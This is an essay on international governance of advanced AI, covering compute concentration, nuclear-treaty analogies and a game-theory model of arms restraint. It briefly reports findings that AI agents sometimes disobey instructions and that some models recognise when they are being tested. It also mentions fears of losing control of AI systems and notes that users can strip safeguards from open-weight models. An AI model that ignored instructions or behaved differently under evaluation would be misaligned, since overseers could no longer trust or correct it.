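# International cooperation on the military, economic and social effects of advanced AI

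## What advanced AI changes and what a cooperative regime has to do

International cooperation on advanced AI is the effort by governments to agree on how they build, use and share the most capable AI systems. These are general-purpose systems, at least as capable as today's best, that can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer, and can therefore alter the military, economic or political power of states. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency to oversee work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. It would have been a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded less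 than a year later, because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too difficult for one body. The tasks of a looser arrangement depend a good deal on how the technology works.

### How companies make and run advanced AI

The main physical input to advanced AI is compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Companies link thousands of these chips in data centres to work on one problem. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A compute threshold is the total above which a rule applies.

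Before training, a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and can do nothing useful. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a word in a piece of text, and software adjusts the weights to make the right fragment more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text and computer code makes the model fluent in grammar, style and patterns of reasoning. Developers then train it further, partly on text that other models have generated and partly on tasks whose answers a program can check. The result is a file of weights, which anyone who has it can copy.

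Deployment means running the trained model, which also requires chips. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse and cut customers off. Or it can publish the weights, as the makers of open-weight models do. Users can then adapt the model to their own language or industry, but nobody can take it back.

Agents account for a growing share of AI use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up to assess the technology, defines an agent as a system that plans and acts on its own towards goals, using the tools available to it. An agent can browse the web, run code or direct other agents for long stretches with little human oversight. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. UN News' *‘The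 science is here’* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said at the launch that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

### The pace in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the total stock of chips could handle 4.6 times as much agent work in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while its peak arithmetic speed rose only 2.6-fold. Agents keep long records of their work in memory, so memory and the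 links between chips matter as much as raw arithmetic. The 4.6-fold figure is modelled, and when Epoch AI checked one leading chip against a real AI model, the chip delivered about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow.

The other measurement concerns what agents can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an agent can complete. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, estimates that this length doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year. The measurement covers only software tasks, and the panel acknowledges that testing in general is weak, because models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests and some can recognise when they are being tested. The trend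 is still uncomfortable for diplomats, because the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. If the trend holds, the tasks an agent can complete will by then be about three to six times as long as in July 2026.

### Who has the compute

Very few countries can do any of this at the frontier. The UN panel reports that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. A Chinese machine called LineShine heads the TOP500, a separate, older and better-known ranking of supercomputers, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*.

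Other estimates also put the United States ahead but differ on China's share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts by owner, gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his country had half of global computing power in 2025 and would have 80% by 2028, with China at 15%, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*.

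The estimates differ partly because they count different things and partly because information is missing. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. The United States is clearly ahead, but China's share could be half or double any single figure, which is a concern for any proposal to define limits in terms of compute.

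The supply chain is also concentrated. According to the UN panel, one firm holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in Europe for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan for making the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71% of the world's AI compute. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

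By the panel's figures, an agreement between only two governments, Washington and Beijing, would cover about 90% of the listed computing power. But they would be making promises about machines that mostly belong to companies, and some 190 other countries would have to trust the result.

### Effects that cross borders

Much AI regulation will be domestic, as the Carnegie Endowment accepts. The case for international rules is that a government cannot manage some of AI's effects inside its own territory.

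Advanced AI could leave nuclear-armed states less time to recognise a false alarm. If one state connects an AI system to its missile warning network so that its commanders receive a recommendation within seconds, its rival may fear losing its forces before it has decided anything, and automate too. Each has responded sensibly to the other, but neither can safely restore the lost time alone, because the state that slows down first is more exposed. This example is hypothetical, but the Carnegie Endowment lists damage to nuclear deterrence among the worries that policymakers and researchers have voiced. The UN's scientific panel can't help much here, because the resolution that created it confines it to non-military matters.

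AI's economic effects spread between countries through ordinary trade. For example, an insurer in a middle-income country might replace most of its two hundred claims clerks with an agent that runs in an American data centre. The country would lose the income tax those clerks paid, while the subscription fee and most of the profit would go abroad. The UN panel raises this concern about countries that rely on taxing labour, if AI shifts production towards capital in a few firms and countries. It is unsettled whether AI will do this on a large scale. The panel cites Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who in 2025 found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard, who found almost no effect in Denmark. If the losses come, the clerks' government can tax the foreign supplier, but it then risks losing a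 service on which its firms depend. It has no claim on the income the supplier earns in its own home country.

On social harm, the UN panel cites an estimate that people have used apps and other tools to turn images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into sexualised deepfakes. A government can ban such an app and prosecute the offenders it catches, but it cannot reach a developer abroad, and if the app runs on an open-weight model there may be no service to shut down. Offenders can also retrain open models on abuse material. A country's ban therefore protects its children only to the extent that other countries enforce similar rules.

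### Why the gains and the dangers come together

Advanced AI is dual use: the same capability serves good and bad purposes, so it is hard to permit one and forbid the other. The clearest evidence comes from computer security, where finding a flaw takes the same work whether someone then fixes it or exploits it. In the spring of 2026 companies tested new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, on widely used software, and the UN panel describes the results. One model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be among the most secure in the world. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during 2025; with the help of such models it fixed 423 in April 2026. These are large gains for defenders. But a model also took publicly known flaws in Linux, which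 runs most of the world's servers, and wrote reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

The biological case is similar, but the evidence is weaker. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has covered more than 200 million proteins and sped up drug design. The UN panel also reports studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but adds that the extent of this risk remains poorly understood. AlphaFold is a specialised tool, so it does not by itself show that a single model will help develop both medicines and weapons. It does show that this kind of knowledge is valuable enough that few governments would give it up as a precaution.

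Developers can partly separate beneficial from harmful uses by controlling access. Those with the strongest cybersecurity models limited them to a select group of organisations, which kept the models from most attackers but also from most defenders, including those in countries that no developer invited. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the panel rates the safeguards on private models as insufficient, and users can remove them from open-weight models. Specialised systems are easier to govern. For example, a program that has screened over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease has little criminal or military use. General-purpose models are the hardest to govern, and they receive most of the investment.

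### What a regime is and the jobs it has to do

An international regime is the set of rules, procedures and institutions through which states coordinate on one issue, whether or not a treaty binds them. The climate regime includes a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. It also includes an agency with staff and a budget, the World Meteorological Organization, along with scientific assessments, funds and reporting practices. A regime can also include voluntary pledges, which are weaker than treaties because a government or company can drop them without breaking the law. In July 2023, for example, seven AI companies agreed with the White House on safeguards that no statute required. The Carnegie Endowment expects early progress on AI to rely on pledges because treaties take so long to negotiate and ratify. It also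 expects a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with no single authority above them.

The same paper gives such a complex four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and promoting collective security. These describe the ends reasonably well, but a finer division into nine functions is more useful for finding where an arrangement would fail. "Collective security" covers several different tasks, and states' willingness to take part also needs explaining.

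1. Give states a reason to join. A government that expects to win the race, or to enjoy the safety that others pay for, will otherwise stay out, and the members will have tied only their own hands.
2. Agree on the facts. Two governments that disagree about what a model can do, or about what caused an accident, will spend a crisis arguing over the evidence.
3. Set limits on the most dangerous development. At present developers define their own risk thresholds, with no common standard and no outside verification. A firm under commercial pressure can move its own line.
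4. Check that states keep to the limits. Without checks, even an honest government has to plan for a rival that cheats, and planning for it can look a lot like cheating.
5. Restrain military use. Civilian rules could work perfectly while two armed forces automated their way into a war.
6. Share the gains, and help with the losses. The UN panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. If they get nothing from the rules, they have little reason to refuse a company or a customer that wants to escape them.
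7. Set social standards. Where these are missing, abusive services move to the most permissive country and serve everyone else from there.
8. Enforce the rules. If a breach costs nothing, the states that comply carry the burden and the state that breaks the agreement takes the advantage.
9. Decide, and go on deciding. Somebody must have the authority to settle disputes and revise the limits, or a rule that made sense in 2026 will cover the wrong systems a year or two later.

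Several of these jobs conflict. Sharing advanced AI widely spreads the capability that the limits are meant to contain. Inspectors need to see data centres that armed forces and companies would rather keep closed, and a membership broad enough to be fair may be too slow to revise a technical threshold in time. A regime could do most of the nine jobs well and still fail because it does one badly, since limits that nobody can check, or checks that lead to no penalty, give a rival little reason to hold back.

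## What the nuclear record teaches and where the comparison fails

Governments have twice tried to do most of these jobs for nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States offered to place its atomic industry under an international authority, but the talks had failed by the end of the year. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and nearly every country has since joined it. Writers on AI governance often cite both episodes, but they disagree about how much can be learned from either.

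### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The committee passed the work to consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March, the consultants thought it unrealistic to rely on a treaty that merely outlawed atomic weapons, and they did not believe that inspectors could make such a treaty safe. The same uranium plant can supply a power station or a bomb, so an inspector has to guess what its owner intends.

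*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed international ownership. A UN body called the Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the rest of the design. The authority would mine and refine the ore, run its own reactors, and hold a monopoly on every activity with a military application. Countries could still build power stations under its licence, using "denatured" fuel that supposedly nobody could turn into a bomb. Cheating would be easier to recognise because any national uranium mine would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no government would seize a decisive share if the arrangement collapsed.

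The order of events was harder to settle, because only the United States had bombs. Both governments would first disclose and then hand over their atomic facilities, each in stages. The United States would give up its bombs at the end, and the plan set no date for it to stop making new ones. Even this looked generous to many in Washington. The consultants acknowledged in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that any such plan would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, though they thought it would end anyway.

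President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June, Baruch told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", according to a Carnegie Endowment retrospective (Williams 2005). He made the offer harder to accept. Oppenheimer's group had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, with nothing comparable from the American side at that point.

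Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, identified the problem with this at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, because Washington did not know how far Soviet scientists had got or how much uranium they had. Baruch was asking Moscow to show both cards before the United States decided whether to stay in the game. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the arrangement as a hidden American veto, since the United States could stop after the survey, having given up very little.

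The public quarrel was about a different veto, the power of permanent members of the UN Security Council to block its decisions. Baruch wanted to remove that power in atomic matters, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, insisted on keeping it. Gromyko's own plan, presented on 19 June, reversed the American order by putting disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. The United States was not going to accept those terms.

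The veto was hotly disputed but probably worth very little. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction was the threat of war, with or without a vote in the Security Council. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* similarly argued during the talks that a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, describes the six months that followed as a debate in name only. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan failed because Moscow could still block it in the Security Council.

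### Why the Soviet Union refused

Moscow had good reasons to dislike the terms. Some American generals wanted to strike the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb, but American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about where the facilities were. An international survey would have revealed the locations. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN authority, as they dominated the UN. In a 2025 RAND study, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance (summarised in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). They draw the lesson that a rival will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

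But better terms might not have been enough. Stalin committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the failure as having several causes, each sufficient on its own, though they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

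Later events came close to testing the unfair-terms explanation. United Nations records show that, once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, an American delegate told the General Assembly that nuclear fuel would be removed from American and Soviet weapons at exactly the same moment. This removed the most obvious unfairness in the order of events, but there was still no agreement. Relations had deteriorated badly by then, so this is weak evidence about what Stalin would have accepted in 1946, though it does suggest that a fair timetable is not enough to secure agreement.

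Washington wasn't very committed either. Many officials thought they could keep ahead in any arms race. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Even if both sides had been more committed, Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union to threaten its existence. This conflict between transparency and security is the part of the 1946 record that is hardest to blame on Baruch, Stalin or anyone else.

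### The bargain of 1968

Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a US defence secretary's forecast that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. More might follow as the cost fell. The article describes a tacit partnership between Washington and Moscow to prevent this, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

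The treaty rests on an exchange, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes when discussing how the model might apply to AI. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections that check for diversion to weapons. The promise to disarm is less firm because it has no deadline, whereas countries that give up the bomb accept inspectors.

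According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this worked where the Baruch Plan had failed because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. By the 1960s each could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. More warheads therefore added little to either side's security, but a bomb in a third country's hands could drag both into a war. Both Moscow and Washington had an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries, and neither had to disarm first or let the other's inspectors look for its secrets to do so.

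The NPT complicates the lesson about locking in an advantage, because it did lock one in. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. Most other countries joined anyway. They got access to civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not arm, and few of them could have matched a superpower. The lesson should therefore be that an unequal agreement is unlikely to attract a rival who expects to catch up in a few years, as the Soviet Union did, but can attract countries with little hope of catching up if they get something in return.

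The treaty's record is good, with serious exceptions. The wave of new nuclear states that American officials feared did not come, and four of the eight countries in the forecast never built a bomb: Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. The treaty was not the only reason for this restraint, since Germany, Japan and Australia were also under American protection. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it and joined the treaty in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

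Disarmament has gone less well. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023. Countries that gave up the option of a bomb have some reason to feel that the deal demanded more of them than of the nuclear powers.

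### Hatz's review of 43 studies

For advocates of a binding AI treaty, the nuclear record is about the best precedent available. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT and the IAEA, along with the chemical weapons treaty and its inspectorate, as the strongest models for commitments that can be verified and enforced. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, asked more generally what, if anything, scholars gain from the comparison.

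She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that draws on the nuclear domain to derive lessons for AI governance, and followed up the reference lists. Forty-three works met her criteria. They fall into four problem areas:

- The early years of a transformative technology, including the scientists' attempts at secrecy and the Baruch Plan.
- International security and strategy. One model in this group found that investment in safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
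- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and also the most criticised.
- Domestic safety regulation, which borrows from the licensing, liability and incident-reporting rules for nuclear power.

Hatz mainly argues that most objections to the nuclear comparison miss what these authors use it for. Few of them want to copy a nuclear institution. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, which help an analyst say exactly how the AI case differs. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and for them a difference between the technologies can be useful because it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Still others cite 1946 to show that governments have seriously considered radical proposals before.

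The claim about concepts and mistakes is persuasive, but the one about radical proposals is weaker. The United States once offered to give up its atomic monopoly, which shows that such an offer is possible, but the offer failed, so it is not a precedent for success. Hatz's sample is also limited because it excludes work that discusses the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, as many short critiques do. The 43 works she reviewed therefore come mostly from people who had already decided that the comparison was worth making, and they can't be used to judge how often it misleads, only how scholars use it.

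### General-purpose and mostly private

The best-known objections to the comparison come from Afina and Lewis (2023) in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House. A nuclear weapon needs special materials that states can control and inspectors can detect. Afina and Lewis argue that AI is general-purpose software, so safeguards like the IAEA's would not work. They would rather borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration's process for approving medicines and from the UN's climate science panel. They are right about most of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI, but each difference weakens only some of the lessons from the nuclear record.

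The first difference is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Oppenheimer's group could propose international ownership of the world's atomic industry because that industry barely existed. AI is already used throughout the economy, so no government will hand ownership of the entire technology to the UN.

The idea of controlling only the dangerous activities still applies to AI, but it requires a reliable way to separate them from safe ones. The 1946 plan relied on denatured fuel for this, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel is not technically possible, although experts at the time believed it was. The nearest equivalent in AI is training a model to refuse harmful requests, which users of open-weight models can undo. A regime that shared AI widely in reliance on such safeguards would repeat the 1946 plan's mistake.

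Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, sensibly distinguishes between two kinds of dangerous AI. A nuclear-style structure may suit AI that is expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is easy to obtain, he looks to the governance of genetic engineering.

Private ownership of AI changes who can make promises about it. Truman could offer up atomic plants because his government controlled them, but a president who made the same offer for AI today would be offering property that belongs to companies such as Microsoft or Google. McNamara (2024) adds that scientists on government programmes shaped nuclear arms control, whereas many of today's AI experts work in or near the companies that regulation would bind.

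Still, governments can bind companies through domestic law, and the nuclear regime already depends on this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that states, rather than the IAEA, operate export controls. They coordinate these controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An AI treaty would need the same kind of domestic law, but much more of it and much earlier.

### Easy to copy and hard to detect

The main weakness of the NPT as a template for AI is that model weights can be copied. A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, so inspectors can count it, and a theft leaves a shortfall in their accounts. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Nuclear-style non-proliferation therefore cannot work once a model has leaked or its developer has published it.

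Chips are a better candidate, because they are physical and come from a few suppliers. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who make this case, also accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing model weights could undermine controls on hardware.

The nuclear record is more relevant on secrecy, and it suggests that a lead kept by secrecy may be too short to be of much use. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and the first Soviet test came about four years after the first American one. In one of the works that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. He therefore advises against leaving safety research until just before a developer reaches powerful AI.

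Afina and Lewis's argument is strongest on detection. Nuclear inspectors can find minute traces of material that a government has tried to hide. A data centre that trains a dangerous model leaves no comparable traces, and from outside it may look like one that runs a shopping site. Inspectors would need closer access to tell them apart, so the conflict between transparency and security that defeated the 1946 plan is likely to be worse for AI. Mauricio Baker, another author in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He argues that the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Work on those methods would have to start well before any treaty.

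### Disputed risks and no obvious stopping point

Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, while Hiroshima had left no doubt about the bomb. The UN panel's later findings on unreliable agents are relevant, but they are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than the destruction of a city. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that key states agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957 and do not yet agree about AI. It looks to international summits and scientific reports to help them reach agreement.

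This objection proves less than it seems. Everyone in the 1946 talks had seen what an atomic bomb does, and the talks still failed. Stalin does not appear to have feared the weapon's effects or an arms race, and most American officials were not looking more than a decade ahead. Agreement that a technology is dangerous may well be necessary for a treaty, but the NPT came only after another twenty years and a change in what the superpowers stood to gain.

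Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the value of a first nuclear weapon is binary, since even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI is continuous. This difference gets less attention than others but should worry admirers of the NPT most, because a rule against crossing a line is much harder to write for AI, and a line drawn last year may mean little this year.

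Zaidi and Dafoe identify a related problem, which is that AI has no obvious plateau beyond which more capability brings little benefit. Nuclear weapons do have one. Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, more weapons bring it little, and that plateau allowed Washington and Moscow to worry less about each other and more about other countries. With AI, a country in the lead may go on gaining from its lead, and a country behind has no known level of capability at which it could feel safe. Boudreaux and colleagues therefore think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance between them would look like.

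## When rival states have reason to cooperate

A state that gains each time it moves ahead of a rival may still hold back if it expects to lose more later than it gains now. Game theorists study this choice with a repeated game, in which the same two players face the same decision many times. A very simple version shows what an agreement between distrustful rivals depends on.

### Restraint as a repeated game

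Suppose that two states have agreed to limit dangerous AI development. Each year, each of them either keeps to the limit or secretly races ahead. Three numbers describe how well a state does in a single year:

- T is its payoff if it cheats while the other complies.
- R is its payoff if both show restraint.
- P is its payoff if both race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best if it races while the other complies, second best if both comply, third best if both race, and worst if it complies while the other races. If the two states met only once, each would race, because racing is better for it whatever the other does. Both would then be worse off than if both had complied.

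Repetition gives them something to lose. Let d be the weight a state puts on next year compared with this year, from 0 (none) to 1 (equal weight). Let q be the chance each year that the other side catches any cheating, after which both race for good. Cheating for one year brings an immediate gain of T − R. If the other side notices, the cheater loses R − P in every later year. That loss counts as d(R − P) next year, d²(R − P) the year after, and so on, which adds up to d(R − P)/(1 − d). It follows only with probability q, so restraint pays when

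q · d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives a tidier form:

d · q · (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) · (T − R)

The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat every year until someone notices, because it takes the same gamble each year.

If R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the left side is 1.8q. At T = 5, the right side is 0.2, so a detection chance of about 11% a year is enough. At T = 10, the required chance rises to 39%, and at T = 21 the other side must catch every violation. At T = 25, the right side is 2.2, and even certain detection is not enough because the left side cannot exceed 1.8. The payoffs are invented, so these percentages don't apply to any real treaty, but the example shows how quickly the required detection chance can rise with the gain from cheating, until even perfect inspection cannot deter it.

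Patience also matters. With T = 5 and d = 0.5, a state has reason to show restraint only if violations are certain to be detected. A government might have a d that low if it expected to lose office soon or thought the race would end within a couple of years.

Frequent checks and quick responses can partly offset a large gain from cheating. If the parties check on each other and respond about ten times a year, each period is shorter and d rises to about 0.99. A detection chance of about 11% per period, or roughly 69% over a year, is then enough even with T = 25. The cheater collects the high payoff for only a few weeks before the other side can react.

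### What the game leaves out

That last result assumes that the victim can still catch up. If a few months of racing in secret gave a state a lead that nobody could close, it would keep receiving T after being detected, and the threat to race would do little to deter it.

The game also assumes that the victim always responds to the cheating it detects. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often hasn't, because it is reluctant to call out violations that might disrupt negotiations. The paper adds that Washington may keep to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If a government acts on only half the violations it finds, the chance of detection needed in the first example doubles to 22%. False alarms, by contrast, can end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

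A game between two players with fixed payoffs is also a poor model of diplomacy. A government may not know what its own AI companies are doing, and the game leaves out how the two sides divide the concessions. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points to a tension, identified by the strategist Thomas Schelling, between the gains both sides would share from a deal and each side's wish for the best possible terms. Rivals who disagree over terms may never get as far as discussing inspections. Some also negotiate to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, counts advantage as one of three historical aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that the Nixon administration combined these aims when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

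Finally, the game applies only if both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. But an AI race also produces medicines, software and economic growth. If a government thinks losing some of these would outweigh the benefits of restraint, its P is higher than its R, and the two states have no bargain to protect.

### How much a lead is worth

How much a state could gain by cheating therefore matters a great deal, and experts disagree about the amount. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks.

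The political scientist James Fearon gives a strong reason to think that T is modest between nuclear powers. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI lead would change this only if the leading state could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop almost every weapon launched in return. To destroy them all, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. That would take thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together, and the defender could add decoys. Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defence would be even harder, because an opponent could smuggle a bomb into a city or send one into a port by underwater drone.

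Fearon uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on the technology staying weak. He accepts that a lead could help a state take territory that is not vital to a nuclear rival, and that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. His argument about conquest is convincing, but it is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, which are the great majority. It also doesn't cover the commercial gains that a government might want for their own sake.

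Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more worried. He forecast in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. But much of his argument concerns the harm from racing, which is P in the game. Rivals cut corners when they hurry. AI companies used to hold some new models back for many months, whereas their reports now typically describe outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks. Brundage fears that governments under similar pressure could accidentally start a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people can intervene, or lose control of an AI system.

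If he is right, agreement becomes easier to sustain, provided that governments see the danger. If P falls from 1 to −5 in the earlier example and everything else stays the same, a detection chance of about 31% is enough at T = 25, where previously no chance was enough. Brundage also cites a finding by RAND researchers that the leading companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state hackers, which gives reason to doubt that a lead would last. A state that expects to copy its rival's model in a few months has less reason to panic about coming second.

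Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. A government may attack first if it believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence, would use such fears by having states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

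Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have, and that moving faster could be safer if governments could observe one another's progress. That condition is demanding because, as she acknowledges, openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that discloses its work may lose out to one that doesn't. Moving faster without openness would shorten the dangerous period, but states would be just as ignorant of their rivals' progress while it lasted and would have less time to correct a mistake.

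### Why inspection can make a deal less attractive

In the game, a higher chance of detection has no drawbacks. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that in practice it can make the inspected state less secure, and that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit arms. An inspector who can tell whether a base holds forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

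In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal is possible only if inspection reveals enough that secret arming would probably fail, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces. These requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of openness. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even when both states would be better off with one.

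Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, if inspection revealed only violations, some level of inspection could sustain a deal however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see any arming at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. In the simple game, no deal could hold at T = 25 because the cheater had a full year's head start.

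Iraq is their clearest case of a severe trade-off between allowing inspections and staying secure. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspecting that office and his palaces would have revealed how to reach him. Washington mostly took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and invaded in 2003.

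Successful arms agreements between rival states have mostly avoided intrusive inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could easily see it. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain also resisted inspections of its forces because they would have shown how weak its defences were. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections when they banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, but only after American officials had dropped their demand to inspect any site at any time.

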